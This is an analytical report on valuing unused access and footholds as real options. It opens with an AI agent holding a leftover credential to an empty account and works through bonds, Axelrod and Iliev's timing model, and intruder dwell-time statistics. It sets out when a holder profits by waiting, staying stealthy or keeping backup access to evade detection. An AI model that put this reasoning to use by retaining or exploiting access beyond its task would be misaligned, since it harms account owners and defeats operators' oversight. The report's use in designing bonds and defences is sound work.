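# Persistent access and footholds valued as real options

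## Why unused access has a value

An AI agent with an unused credential to an empty account, such as a password or cryptographic key, can take nothing today, but its access may still be valuable. Money may arrive next month, the credential may still work then, and the agent can check the balance before it acts. Economists call a position like this a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a real-world action later, when more is known. The theory developed around business investments, such as a firm's right to develop an oil field or build a second factory, and it offers a way to estimate the value of unused access.

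A foothold is access to a system that its holder can use again later. An operator may grant one by giving an agent a key to do a job, or leave one behind by forgetting to revoke the key when the job ends. An intruder gets one by breaking in. The value of a foothold depends less on how it was obtained than on how likely it is to keep working and what it may later let the holder reach. The valuation measures what the access is worth to a holder who would use it for gain, whether that is the agent, the person running it or a thief who has taken it over, so it requires no assumptions about what AI agents want.

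### Defection and bonds

To defect is to break the terms on which somebody extended trust or access, for gain. One old remedy is a bond, which is money or other collateral that the holder of that trust or access forfeits if found to have defected. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) considers bonds as a way to keep law enforcers from taking bribes. Because an officer may get away with taking a bribe, he weighs it against the expected forfeiture, which is the bond multiplied by the probability that defection leads to its loss. A $10,000 bond with a one-in-ten chance of loss has an expected forfeiture of $1,000. If nothing else restrains him and he cares only about average outcomes, the bond will stop him from taking a $900 bribe but not a $1,100 one.

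Whoever sets the bond therefore starts from the profit that defection could bring, and blockchain designers do the same. In a proof-of-stake blockchain, the people who run the computers that confirm transactions must first lock up money as a stake, and the protocol can confiscate ("slash") the stake of anyone who provably breaks the rules. Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, count such a system as safe when the least an attacker must lose exceeds the most an attacker can gain. *Elastic Restaking Networks* (2025) applies the same condition to networks that reuse one stake to secure several services. Such a network is secure exactly when no coalition can attack it at a profit.

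An attacker's profit can be far smaller than the value of the assets a system holds. Deb and colleagues point out that in June 2023, Ethereum carried about $410 billion of assets on about $33 billion of stake. They argue that this need not make it unsafe, because an attacker profits only from transactions that someone acts on outside the blockchain before the fraud is discovered, as when an exchange pays out cash. It is still useful for an attack to cost somewhat more than it brings in. Durvasula and Roughgarden show in *Robust Restaking Networks* that if attacks always cost 10% more than they bring in, a sudden loss of 0.1% of the stake cannot grow into a total loss of more than 1.1%.

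Bonds for AI agents are mostly still proposals. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), decentralised systems have so far mainly handled payments between agents, and using economic penalties to govern behaviour remains an opportunity for research. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit computing credits and lose them when they violate a contract, or that clients hold an agent's pay in escrow until they have checked the work. It leaves the detailed design for later. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes an economy of agents that write their own rules, in which human owners put up the collateral and bear the sanctions. This addresses the worry that a program may have no money of its own to lose, but the main experiments were still running when the paper came out.

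*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the incentives in more detail. An agent with a good reputation attracts business of volume v, and each period it either works honestly for a fee or steals a fraction θ of v. If it steals, it loses a stake equal to a fraction κ of v and pays a fixed cost to start again, perhaps under a new name. Its immediate gain is (θ − κ)v, less the cost of restarting. The stake is also costly for honest agents, who could have used the money elsewhere. The model covers only stakes smaller than the share an agent can steal, so deterrence also depends on the restart cost and the loss of future business.

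When v is zero, there is nothing to steal and the agent posts no stake. This is correct within the model, because the agent can steal only what clients entrust to it, and the stake grows with the business. The problem is access that nobody counts as business, such as a leftover password to someone's empty account. The password adds nothing to v, and if money later arrives in the account, the stake stays the same because nobody has recorded that the agent can reach it.

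It is easy to confuse what the agent has taken, what it could take now, and what the right to choose later is worth. For the empty account, the first two are both $0. A static tally, which counts what an agent has already taken or could take at once on a given date, covers only those two and comes to zero. An auditor could repeat it every month for a year and correctly get zero each time, without learning anything about what the password was worth. The password's worth is its option value, which is what the right is worth today, including the value of being able to wait or never act.

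### Real options

The idea of valuing such rights in business comes from a puzzle about debt. Tax systems reward companies for borrowing, yet companies do not borrow as much as they can. To explain this, Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, split the value of a firm in two:

V = V(A) + V(G)

V(A) is the value of the assets the firm has in place. V(G) is the present value of its options to make further investments. To isolate the options, Myers considered a firm with no assets in place and a single investment opportunity. One period from now, the firm can pay an amount I and receive an asset worth V(s), where s is the state of the world at that time. It will invest only if V(s) is greater than I, so the firm has value today, even with no assets in place, as long as there is some chance that V(s) will exceed I. The published article, *Determinants of corporate borrowing*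 (1977), called such rights "real options".

The empty account can be described in the same terms. V(A) is zero, the credential is the single opportunity, V(s) is next month's balance, and I is the expected forfeiture. This forfeiture is the strike price, the amount the holder must give up to exercise the option.

Myers also considered a firm that promises to invest whatever happens and puts the money in escrow to back the promise. This lowers the firm's value because the firm must invest even when the asset turns out to be worth less than it costs. Debt, by contrast, makes the firm pass up some worthwhile projects. If the firm owes its creditors a payment P that falls due after the investment decision, its shareholders gain from investing only when V(s) exceeds I + P. Myers treated these lost projects as a cost of borrowing. Someone who sets a bond on an agent wants this effect. The agent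 pays only if it acts, so the extra charge makes it pass up some opportunities it would otherwise have taken.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the general theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. An OECD discussion of cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions that give delay a value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn more. The empty account meets all three. Nobody knows what the balance will be. Using the credential is hard to undo, because a theft tends to lead to discovery and puts the bond at risk. The holder can also see the balance before committing to anything. If any of these conditions were missing, there would be little point in keeping the decision open. A holder who already knew next month's balance could decide today what to do then, and one who could reverse a withdrawal without loss might as well try it.

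Uncertainty often lowers the worth of an asset to someone who must take the bad outcomes with the good, but it raises the worth of an option. The holder keeps the whole gain if the value turns out to be above the strike price, and otherwise does nothing and loses nothing, however far the value falls short. A wider range of outcomes therefore increases the possible gains without increasing the possible losses.

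### The empty account in numbers

Suppose the account has a 10% chance of holding $1m next month and will otherwise be empty. The credential has an 80% chance of still working then, whether or not the money arrives. Using it costs an expected $50,000, for example from a 10% chance of forfeiting a $500,000 bond. The example assumes the holder cares only about averages, and it ignores discounting, which would reduce the result by about $300 over one month at an interest rate of 5% a year.

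If the money arrives and the credential still works, the holder gains $1m less $50,000, or $950,000. In every other case the holder does nothing, at no cost. The option value is

0.8 × 0.1 × $950,000 = $76,000.

A holder who has to act next month whatever the balance will risk the bond for an empty account nine times in ten. The average gain is 10% of $1m less an average forfeiture of $50,000, which leaves $50,000, or $40,000 after allowing for the 80% chance that the access survives. This is $36,000 less than the access is worth to a holder who can choose whether to act, so the choice is worth $36,000. The same figure can be calculated from the forfeitures that the free holder avoids, as 0.8 × 0.9 × $50,000. Acting today would be worse than either course, since it loses $50,000 on average and brings in nothing.

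The effect of uncertainty shows up if the average balance stays at $100,000 while the spread changes.

| Next month's balance | Option value | Value if the holder must act |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 for certain | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| $200,000 with probability 50%, otherwise nothing | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| $1m with probability 10%, otherwise nothing | $76,000 | $40,000 |
| $10m with probability 1%, otherwise nothing | $79,600 | $40,000 |

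The right-hand column stays the same, while the option value rises towards $80,000 because the holder pays the strike price less and less often. But the spread raises the option's value only if some of the possible balances fall below the strike price. If the balance were either $60,000 or $140,000 with equal chances, the holder would act in both cases, and the option would be worth $40,000, the same as if the balance were certain.

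Writers differ on which of these figures to call option value. *Real Options*, a text on investment in telecommunications, starts from the conventional "static" net present value, the forecast return on a plan that managers carry out passively, and adds the value of being able to change course. By that method, the static part is $40,000, the options add $36,000, and the expanded value is $76,000. This report uses "option value" for the whole $76,000. A static tally is much cruder than static net present value, since it leaves out even the forecast and comes to zero. Environmental economists use a related term, quasi-option value, for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. A holder who had to decide today what to do next month would do best to commit to acting, which is worth $40,000, so the quasi-option value in this example is the remaining $36,000.

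The figures so far are the holder's. The account's owner has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.1 × $1m, or $80,000, and the remaining $4,000 is what the holder expects to forfeit. Earlier work on security examined the owner's losses. In *Using real options to value losses from cyber attacks*, Smith and Amoruso (2006) proposed using real options to measure what a company loses when it loses digital assets, arguing that purchase price and installation costs miss much of what those assets are worth. They used binomial trees, in which value can move in one of two directions at each step. The balance in the empty account follows a tree with a single step.

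Much of the result depends on two assumptions. One is that the holder can check the balance for free. This is realistic on most public blockchains, where anyone can see what an address holds. With an ordinary bank account, the holder may have to log in to see the balance. If logging in already puts the whole bond at risk, the holder pays the $50,000 before knowing the balance, and the value drops back to $40,000.

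The other assumption is that the credential is equally likely to survive whether or not the money arrives. A careful owner changes the keys before moving $1m into an account. If that habit cuts the chance of survival to 20% in the month the money arrives, the option is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × $950,000, or $19,000, even if the credential almost always survives months when the account stays empty. Average survival can therefore be misleading, because the option's value depends on whether the credential still works when there is something to take.

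## When to use access and when to hold it

The holder of the empty account had one date on which to act. Someone whose access lasts for years has to decide repeatedly whether to use it, and each use makes it more likely that somebody will notice and shut it off. Using the access on a poor day may leave nothing for a good one, but if the holder waits too long, the owner may change the keys first.

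Armies that crack an enemy's code have long faced the same problem. They can win a battle with what they read, but a suspiciously lucky victory may prompt the enemy to change the code. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) models when to risk such a resource and when to save it for something more important. Its example is a dice game in which a player who accepts any roll makes $7 on average, and one who waits for a three or more makes $8.25. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) extends the model to states that can break into a rival's computers, whether through a secret software flaw, an insider or both. The reasoning applies equally to a foothold.

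### Axelrod and Iliev's model

Time runs in periods, here years. At the start of each year the holder sees the stakes, s, which are what it would gain by using the access that year. It does not know the stakes in any later year, but it does know how often each level comes up. Nothing the holder does affects the stakes, and this year's stakes are no guide to next year's. The other terms are:

- T, the threshold: the lowest stakes at which the holder uses the access.
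- G(T), the average gain in the years when the holder uses it, which is the average of all stakes at or above T.
- P, Persistence: the probability that the access survives to the next year if the holder does not use it.
- S, Stealth: the probability that it survives to the next year if the holder does use it. This is normally lower than P.
- w, the discount factor: what a dollar received next year is worth today. Axelrod and Iliev take 0.9 as typical.

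Stealth can be well above zero even when the victim detects the attack. According to *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (2018), an attacker can strike again in the gap between detection and repair, and can lengthen that gap by making the intrusion harder to find or remove.

Let V be the value of the access at the start of a year, before the holder has seen the stakes. With probability Pr(s ≥ T) the stakes reach the threshold. The holder then gains G(T) on average and keeps a chance S of having the access next year, which is worth wSV today. Otherwise it gains nothing this year and keeps a chance P, worth wPV. Therefore

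V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV.

V appears on both sides because a holder who still has the access next year is back in the same position. Collecting the terms in V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)].

The numerator is the average gain per year while the access lasts. The denominator is the rate at which its future value shrinks. Discounting and accidental loss would remove 1 − wP of that value each year even if the holder never used the access, and each year of use removes a further w(P − S). Lowering the threshold T increases both the numerator and the denominator, and the best threshold is the one that maximizes V.

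### The die example

Suppose a fair die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. Using the access halves its chance of surviving the year.

| Threshold | Chance of use each year | Average gain when used | Value of the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
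| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The best threshold is 3. In that row, the numerator is 0.667 × 4.5 = 3 and the denominator is 1 − 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.52, so V is 5.77.

Now suppose the die comes up 1. Using the access yields 1 now plus a future value of 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, for a total of 3.08. Holding it yields nothing now but has a future value of 0.9 × 0.8 × 5.77, or 4.15, so the holder waits. A static tally taken that day would show nothing stolen and only one unit available to steal, although the access is worth 4.15.

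The two futures differ by w(P − S)V, or 2.08, which is the strike price in the model. The holder gives up part of the access's future, rather than risking a bond as in the empty account case. The best threshold is 3 because stakes of 2 are just below the strike price and stakes of 3 are above it.

Writing c for this strike price, the value can also be put as

V = (average of max(s − c, 0)) / (1 − wP).

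Each year the holder collects the amount by which the stakes exceed c, or nothing if they fall short, as the holder of the empty account did. Dividing the average excess by 1 − wP totals it over the years in which the holder may have that choice. For the die, the average excess is 1.615, and 1.615/0.28 is again 5.77.

### What makes waiting pay

Persistence and Stealth both make access more valuable, but they have opposite effects on patience. The figures below come from Axelrod and Iliev's calculations for the same die. In the first four rows, Persistence rises and Stealth is always half of it. In the last three, Persistence stays at 0.8 and only Stealth changes.

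| Persistence | Stealth | Best threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 3.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 4.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 7.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 12.50 |

The holder should take whatever opportunity is available if the access will probably be gone by next year even if unused, and can be choosier if it will probably last. High Stealth removes the reason to be choosy, since using the access today barely reduces the chance of using it again. In the last row, use doesn't reduce that chance at all, so the holder acts every year.

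If the stakes are the same every year, the holder should use the access at once and for as long as it lasts, since waiting won't bring higher stakes. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who exploit stolen credit card details. With constant stakes of 3.5, the average roll of a die, the access is worth 5.47. This is slightly less than when a die roll sets the stakes, because the holder can't wait for a high-stakes year.

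The stakes in international crises vary much more, so Axelrod and Iliev replace the six payoffs with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the other numbers unchanged, the best policy is to wait for 8 or more, which leaves the access idle in half of all years. When the payoffs are scaled down so that they also average 3.5, the access is worth 6.76. Of the three cases, the one with rare, large stakes gives the holder the most valuable access, which is also left unused most often. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate.

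Axelrod drew a related lesson for treaties, that negotiators can sometimes stage a withdrawal so that the stakes stay roughly even and a surprise breach is never worthwhile for either side. The owner of an account can similarly pay money out as it arrives instead of letting it build up. This helps only if each amount is too small to be worth taking, because when the stakes are even, a holder of access who acts at all will act immediately.

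When a system's owner changes passwords more often, Persistence falls. Each stolen password is then worth less, but its holder also has a reason to use it sooner. Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing market in software flaws to have the same effect. As more people look for flaws, each one is more likely to be discovered, so its price falls and its holder waits less before using it.

Axelrod and Iliev give only rough benchmarks for realistic values of P and S. Attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker lasted 312 days on average. Over three years, other researchers independently rediscovered only about 3–5% of the flaws in Chrome and Firefox, which would put Persistence close to 1. But these figures are for flaws in widely used software. An owner can end a foothold by revoking one credential, even if nobody has found the flaw that let the intruder in, so dwell times are a closer guide.

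### Stuxnet, Saudi Aramco and the trouble with hindsight

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four cases. The best known is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It relied on four zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker, and Axelrod and Iliev take this as a sign of low Persistence. They rate its Stealth as fairly high because it sped up the centrifuges only in short bursts, hid the change from the control panel and went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were also high, because delaying the nuclear programme was worth most before Iran could build a weapon. All three conditions favour immediate use, and Stuxnet was apparently used immediately.

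The second case is Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco shortly after Stuxnet became public. The attack reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and cleaned up within four days. Such low Stealth is a reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev explain Iran's early attack by the high stakes, since Iran presumably felt it had to show audiences at home and abroad that it would respond.

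Their other two cases fit the model less easily. China's army kept up industrial espionage against American targets when the stakes were moderate, even though its victims often discovered it. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected its tools to go out of date soon, or to stay hidden from some targets for years. In 2010 China halted exports of rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China controlled 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so the same threat would not work again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China acted too soon, because its leverage had high Persistence and very low Stealth, and under the model it should have saved that leverage for a bigger crisis.

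These are weak tests, since Axelrod and Iliev described Persistence, Stealth and stakes after they knew what each government had done, and never quantified them. It is hard to think of behaviour that would have counted against the model, because high stakes can explain early use, and timing that the model doesn't explain, as with the rare earths, can be treated as the government's mistake. The cases also include only resources that somebody used, whereas the model's most distinctive implication is that many holders will do nothing for a long time.

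In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin show by example how easily a rival model can fit the same events. Their model leaves out the stakes and lets the gain from an attack rise or fall by a fixed step each period, with a loss if the victim discovers it. For Stuxnet they choose a Persistence of 0.2, a Stealth of 0.8, an initial gain of 5 and a step of 1, and immediate use is always best. With a step of 5, it is best only about 35% of the time. For Saudi Aramco they find that Iran should have attacked immediately if its initial gain was above 5.7 and late if it was below. Since Iran did attack immediately, they infer that it expected a large gain or a very uncertain future. They use the timing of the attack to infer the missing number, so the same timing cannot also test the model.

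Axelrod and Iliev estimate that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by about six months, while Pham, Albanese and Priest, in *A Quantitative Framework to Model Advanced Persistent Threats*, cite an analysis by Ralph Langner that put the delay at two years. According to Langner, the worm could have wrecked Iran's enrichment capacity outright, but its operators would almost certainly have lost the worm soon afterwards. Stealth was therefore partly a choice, since the attackers accepted less damage in each period in exchange for a longer run. Axelrod and Iliev's model treats stealth (S) as fixed, whereas Pham and colleagues model this trade-off by giving an intruder a limited budget of detectable activity in each period. Such an intruder may leave the most valuable machine on a network alone if it is heavily guarded, and collect more in total from the others.

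### A gain that moves from day to day

Paulson and Griffin argue, against Axelrod and Iliev, that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's. Rolling a die each year describes many gains poorly, because an account that holds $1m today will probably hold about as much tomorrow.

The standard real-options model has this feature. Let X be what the holder would gain by using the access now. X moves randomly and continuously in proportion to its current level, and it has no drift, so its average future value equals its value today. There are four other inputs:

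- K is the cost of using the access, including any expected forfeiture.
- σ is the volatility, or how widely X moves in a year.
- ρ is the yearly discount rate.
- λ is the loss rate, the yearly rate at which somebody finds or revokes the access or it expires.

The holder can use the access only once, which amounts to a Stealth of zero.

While the holder waits, the access pays nothing. Its expected growth in value must therefore make up for both discounting and the risk of loss. If F(X) is the value of the option, this means

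½σ²X²F″(X) = (ρ + λ)F(X).

The left side is the growth that F gets on average from random movements in X. It is positive because the holder gains more from a rise in X than it loses from an equal fall. The loss rate simply adds to the discount rate, since a future gain is worth less if the access may not survive to collect it. A value proportional to X raised to the power β satisfies the equation if ½σ²β(β − 1) = ρ + λ. The solution that makes the option worthless when there is nothing to gain is

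β = ½ + √(¼ + 2(ρ + λ)/σ²).

β is always above 1. It is large when the future counts for little compared with the volatility, and close to 1 when waiting is cheap or the gain is very volatile.

Two conditions at the threshold complete the solution. When X reaches the threshold X\*, the option must be worth exactly what the holder gets by using it, X\* − K. The slopes of the two values must also match there, or the holder could do better by acting slightly earlier or later. Together these give

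X\* = Kβ/(β − 1),

and for any X below X\* the option is worth

F(X) = (X\* − K)(X/X\*)^β.

The first factor is the holder's net gain on the day it acts. The second is what a dollar received that day is worth now, given the wait, the chance that the access is lost first, and the chance that X never gets that high.

Suppose the expected cost of using the empty account's credential, K, is $50,000 and the gain today, X, is $40,000. Using the access now would lose $10,000. The discount rate is 5% a year. With a volatility of 1, X has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 22% and 165% of its present level a year from now, and a small chance of being many times higher.

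| Volatility σ | Loss rate λ | Chance of surviving a year | Use begins at X\* | Option value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 39% | $100,000 | $8,000 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 82% | $186,600 | $16,700 |
| 1 | 2.95 | 5% | $75,000 | $3,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 39% | $71,100 | $3,000 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 39% | $186,600 | $16,700 |

In the first row, β is 2, so the holder waits until the gain is twice the cost. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found the same multiple for ordinary business projects under assumptions they considered reasonable. The holder would not use the access for a gain of $60,000, $70,000 or $90,000, even though each would bring an immediate profit. The second and last rows match because β depends only on the ratio of ρ + λ to σ². Doubling the volatility therefore has the same effect as cutting the combined discount and loss rate to a quarter.

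The formula suits access to something that already has a fluctuating value, such as a trading account or a customer database. It would value the credential to the empty account at zero, because X moves in proportion to its own level, so a gain of zero stays at zero. For an account that is empty until money suddenly arrives, the die model works better, with most faces of the die set to zero.

### Attackers, defenders and real options

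Goto and Tatsumi (2016), in *Rational Theory of Information Security Battle*, apply the same mathematics to an attacker and a defender who each decide when to invest. Both players' decisions depend on a "trigger", which measures the threat to the defender and the opportunity for the attacker. It moves randomly like X, but with an upward drift of 2% a year. As volatility rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the attacker's threshold for investing rises from 12.16 to 72.88, so the attacker waits for a much better opportunity. Part of the increase comes from the larger scale of the attack, as the attacker's best investment also grows from 1.81 to 4.40.

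However, volatility does not change who moves first. In Goto and Tatsumi's calculations, the attacker moves first only when the target is highly vulnerable, the gain is large or the attack technology is efficient. In their main example, making the attack five times as efficient cuts the threshold from 19.96 to 4.00. The defender moves first in most other cases, which they attribute to attackers having no interest in small gains. Their attacker is deciding when to pay for offensive tools and does not yet hold any access it could lose while waiting, so their results support the claim that volatility affects patience but have no bearing on the loss rate.

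Most other security work with real options takes the defender's perspective. Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags (2017), in *An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment*, model a firm that can suspend a project to install a security patch, and find that greater uncertainty about the cost of attacks makes the option to invest in security more valuable. They also review earlier studies. Gordon and colleagues proposed a "wait-and-see" approach, in which a firm holds back part of its security budget until a breach shows where it is needed. Herath and Herath used data on e-mail and spam to time investment in intrusion detection systems, and Benaroch studied which combination of safeguards to buy. These studies, like Smith and Amoruso's work on valuing lost digital assets, treat the attacker mainly as a source of random losses. This is a particular problem for wait-and-see, because an intruder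 who is also waiting causes no breach for the firm to learn from.

### Unknown stakes and volatility

Anyone valuing a foothold will seldom know σ or the distribution of the stakes. Paulson and Griffin call the stakes too poorly defined to be useful, and point out that every situation looks like high stakes in a polarised political climate. Eerke Boiten wrote on a University of Kent blog, shortly after Axelrod and Iliev's article appeared, that using the model means guessing some probabilities and then measuring the unmeasurable. Axelrod and Iliev say the greatest need is for better ways to estimate the gains from using a resource.

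This is a valid objection to precise valuations. In the table above, increasing the volatility σ from 0.5 to 2 raises the value of the same access from $3,000 to $16,700, so anyone free to choose σ can get almost any value in between.

Boiten also thought the concepts useful, because it makes sense to talk about the variables going up or down even when nobody can measure them. The formula for V in terms of the strike price c, the stakes at which the holder will use the access, supports this view. For any distribution of the stakes, greater Persistence raises both the value of access and the strike price, while greater Stealth raises the value and lowers the strike price. Spreading the stakes more widely around the same average never lowers either one.

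Paulson and Griffin seem to contradict the last of these results, since they find that more variable gains favour early use. They simulated 10,000 random paths of ten steps each and recorded the best date to attack on each path. With steps of size 5, the best date was usually the last, and with steps of size 50 it was usually around the first. But they picked each date after seeing the whole path. An attacker has to decide without knowing whether the gain will rise or fall next, so no attacker could follow a policy of always attacking on the best date.

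The holder can also set limits on the value without knowing the distribution of the stakes. The value is at least the average stakes divided by 1 − wS, because the holder can always use the access every year. It is at most the average stakes divided by 1 − wP, which is what the holder would get by collecting the stakes every year while keeping the chance of survival at P. With average stakes of 3.5 and the other numbers from the die example, the value must lie between 5.47 and 12.50. It approaches the upper limit when the stakes are almost always zero and very rarely enormous. In the continuous model, the option is worth between X − K and X, provided the gain has no upward drift.

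Both the orderings and the limits depend on assumptions that can fail. One is that the chance of access surviving does not depend on the stakes, which is false if a careful owner changes the keys before a large deposit. A simple threshold can also be the wrong policy when today's stakes help predict tomorrow's, as Axelrod showed for a wider class of models. For example, if a deposit of $100,000 usually means that $1m will follow, a holder might sensibly leave the $100,000 but take $90,000 from an account where no further deposits are expected.

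The limits also require an estimate of the average stakes, which may be no easier to get than the rest. An owner can avoid this by capping what the access can reach. Suppose a credential can move at most $10,000 in a year and has no other use. With w = 0.9 and S = 0.4, it is worth at most $10,000/(1 − 0.36), or $15,625, whatever its holder believes about the future.

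## How long intruders stay and what access sells for

The loss rate has more evidence behind it than any other input to an option value, because security firms record how long intruders go unnoticed. Criminals also trade access to company networks, and their prices are a second, cruder guide to what a foothold is worth.

### Dwell times in 2025

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the usual benchmark, covers the break-ins that the Google-owned firm investigated in 2025. The median dwell time, which is the number of days between a compromise and its detection, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. That is still far below the 2015 median of 146 days, reported in SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

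Espionage groups stayed much longer, for a median of 122 days. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get hired by foreign companies and don't need to break in because their employers give them accounts. Several of these workers went unnoticed for more than a year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

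The longest dwell-time figure is for intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that lets an intruder return at will). *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts it at nearly 400 days. That number comes from *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the intruders, a suspected Chinese group and others close to it, stayed undetected for 393 days "on average". This is a mean, which a few very long intrusions can pull well above the median, so it is not directly comparable with the 122 days.

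### From dwell time to option value

If footholds disappear at a constant yearly rate λ, half of them are gone after (ln 2)/λ years, and the average foothold lasts 1/λ years. A dwell time in years therefore converts into a loss rate in one of two ways:

λ = (ln 2)/median, or λ = 1/mean.

If intruders lose access at a constant rate, a median stay of 14 days implies a loss rate of 18.1 a year. The BRICKSTORM intruders' mean stay of 393 days implies a rate of 0.93 a year and a median stay of 272 days, which is still more than twice as long as the typical spy's.

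The continuous-time formula gives an option value for each loss rate. The discount rate stays at 5%, and the volatility σ is assumed to be 0.5. The gain from using the access today, X, is assumed to equal the cost of using it, K, so immediate use nets zero and all of the access's value comes from being able to wait. The last column uses a K of $50,000, as for the empty account.

| Dwell time | Loss rate per year | Chance of lasting a year | Use begins at | Option value | If K is $50,000 |
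|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median) | 18.1 | almost none | 1.09K | 3.1% of K | $1,500 |
| 122 days (median) | 2.07 | 13% | 1.27K | 8.9% of K | $4,400 |
| 393 days (mean) | 0.93 | 40% | 1.43K | 13.0% of K | $6,500 |
| Access never lost | 0 | 100% | 4.27K | 49.1% of K | $24,500 |

This calculation is illustrative because it combines real dwell times with an assumed volatility. If σ is 1 instead of 0.5, the 14-day figure doubles to 6.1% and the 393-day figure rises to 25%.

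The ratios are more informative than the absolute values. An espionage group's access lasts almost nine times as long as the typical intruder's, but the option is worth only about three times as much. This is because the value of waiting grows roughly in line with the likely movement in the gain, which grows with the square root of time. In a typical case, that movement is about 10% over 14 days and about 29% over 122 days.

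The option value falls more slowly than dwell time, which is slightly discouraging for a system's owner. Between 2015 and 2025 the median dwell time fell by 90%, from 146 days to 14. With the other inputs held fixed, that reduces the option value by about two-thirds, from 9.7% of K to 3.1%. Halving the 14-day median would cut the remaining value by a little under 30%.

### What dwell times leave out

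Dwell time can be measured only for detected intrusions, so the figures omit intruders who were still inside a network undetected at the end of 2025, probably including many of the most durable ones. This makes changes in the median hard to interpret, since better detection can raise it. Discovering an intruder who has been inside for a year improves security but adds a long dwell time to the record. Mandiant attributes the median's rise from 11 to 14 days to the number of espionage and North Korean cases it handled, and in the same year organisations found 52% of their intrusions themselves, up from 43%.

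Short log retention also makes dwell time hard to measure. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so if an intrusion began 393 days ago, the logs from at least its first nine months are gone. Yoder and colleagues found that in many BRICKSTORM cases no traces of the original break-in remained. If investigators date a compromise from the oldest remaining trace, they will underestimate the dwell time. An owner who cannot tell how the intruder got in may also leave the same route open.

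Detection does not always end an intruder's access. The BRICKSTORM intruders typically worked through one infected machine and kept two or more others as backups. These were often network appliances, such as VPN gateways, that cannot run ordinary security software. At one victim, after the investigation had started, the intruders installed a fresh copy of BRICKSTORM on an internal server and set it to stay silent until a date months away. The recorded dwell time at that victim ended with the first discovery, but the intruders were still trying to keep a foothold. An owner may also end an intruder's access unknowingly by replacing a server or changing a password, in which case no dwell time is recorded.

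The most serious difficulty is that dwell time mixes Stealth with Persistence. An option formula needs the rate at which access disappears while its holder is waiting. Most of the intruders in the record were copying files, moving between machines or encrypting disks instead of waiting, and any of these activities can expose an intruder. Some intruders reveal themselves on purpose, because an extortionist has to tell the victim whom to pay, and their dwell time measures how long they took to finish. In Mandiant's investigations, the intruders announced themselves in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases.

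Leaving out the announcements barely changes the result. If 14% of the endings behind the 14-day median were the intruder's own choice, the remaining loss rate is 15.5 a year and the option is worth 3.3% of K. But the other 86% include an unknown number of cases in which the intruder's activity led to the discovery. If the intruder's actions caused nine in ten of all endings, idle access would be lost at a rate of about 1.8 a year, and the option would be worth 9.5% of K, three times the figure in the table. The 14-day median is consistent with both cases, so it does not show that idle access is lost quickly.

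This problem affects the espionage figures less. Those intruders used their access to read particular employees' e-mail or copy source code, and half of them still lasted more than four months. Access normally survives at least as long idle as in use, so 122 days is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of how long an idle foothold of that kind lasts. This is an inference, because none of these figures describes footholds that investigators knew to be idle.

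A constant loss rate also describes intruders as a group poorly. With a median of 14 days, it implies that only about one foothold in 400 lasts beyond 122 days. If even one investigation in ten involved spies or North Korean workers, at least one in 20 must have lasted that long. At a constant loss rate with a mean of 393 days, a foothold would have a 1% chance of lasting the five years that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon stayed in some networks.

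It is more realistic to assume a mixture of short-lived and long-lived footholds, in which case a foothold's age is informative. Suppose 90% of new footholds have a median life of 14 days and 10% have a median of 122. After two months, nearly all of the short-lived ones have gone, and about 60% of those that remain are long-lived. A foothold that has survived for a while is therefore a better prospect than a new one, even though nothing about it has changed. ZeroFox's *The Underground Economist* (2026) describes at least one seller trying to profit from this, by advertising access on a criminal forum that had supposedly gone undetected for over a year and offering it as a lasting source of intelligence. The seller had joined the forum the month before and had no reputation, so the claim may be false, but it indicates what the seller thought buyers would pay for.

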